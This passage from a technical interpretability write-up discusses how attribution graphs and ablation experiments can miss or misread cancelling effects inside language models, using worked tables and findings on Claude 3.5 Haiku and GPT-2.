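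Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of changes in their replacement model with the effects in the original. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew over further layers, and the sizes of the effects became much less accurate than their directions. They suspect that holding normalisation fixed is responsible. Missing cancellation could also contribute, but they didn't test for it.

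A graph can also leave out cancellation that the transcoder has captured. By default, it includes only active features, so if one feature suppresses another completely, the suppressed feature doesn't appear. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known people and facts suppress "can't answer" features. Ameisen and colleagues found this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about "Michael Batkin", an invented name. The "can't answer" features were active for Batkin, which showed that something had suppressed them for Jordan. Suppression that works through attention scores, like that of GPT-2's inhibition heads, is missing because the graph takes the attention patterns as given.

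### Measuring effects that oppose each other

Signs are easy to lose when researchers simplify a graph. To decide which nodes matter most, Ameisen and colleagues either ignore the signs of the connections or set the negative ones to zero, then rescale the inputs to each node so that they sum to one. Suppose feature A raises a logit by 3 along one route and lowers it by 2.4 along another, while feature B raises it by 1:

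| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of influence, ignoring signs | 84% | 16% |
| Share of influence, with negative connections set to zero | 75% | 25% |
| Net effect on the logit | +0.6 | +1 |

Both methods rank A far above B, although B has the larger net effect. When a node has large effects in both directions, reporting the positive total, the negative total and the net effect would avoid this mistake. The net effect of 0.6 alone would also be misleading, because it hides the size of A's effect along each route. The influence scores are still informative on average. For pairs of features, their rank correlation with the measured effects of removing the earlier feature was 0.72.

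Removing components separately and together gives more information, as it did for Wang's writers and cancellers. The combination of results can also show whether one component responds to the other. In the example with $v$, the second layer might write $-0.8v$ because it reads $v$, or because it reads something else in the text:

| What the researcher removes | Reading if the second layer responds to $v$ | Reading if it doesn't |
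|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The second layer's write | 1 | 1 |
| The first layer's write | 0 | −0.8 |
| Both writes | 0 | 0 |

Removing the first layer's write is the only test that distinguishes the two explanations. Researchers would need to repeat it with averages instead of zeros to rule out an effect of constants.

Whole components may be too large for this kind of test. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) splits the matrices of attention heads and MLPs into perpendicular directions and finds several overlapping functions in a single head. If one function raises an answer's score and another lowers it, removing the whole head measures only the difference between their effects.

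It also helps to track a write through the later layers. The projection ratio from the GELU-4L study measures how much of the write remains after each layer. For a steering vector, the amount that reaches the layers it is meant to affect matters more than the amount added. A falling ratio alone doesn't show selective cancellation, because gated MLPs shrink most directions. The gated MLPs that Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured removed 15–46% of a random direction on average, depending on the model, and single directions varied widely. It would therefore be unremarkable for an MLP to remove 50% of a feature, but much better evidence of selective cancellation if it consistently removed 90% of one feature and only the usual amount of similar features.
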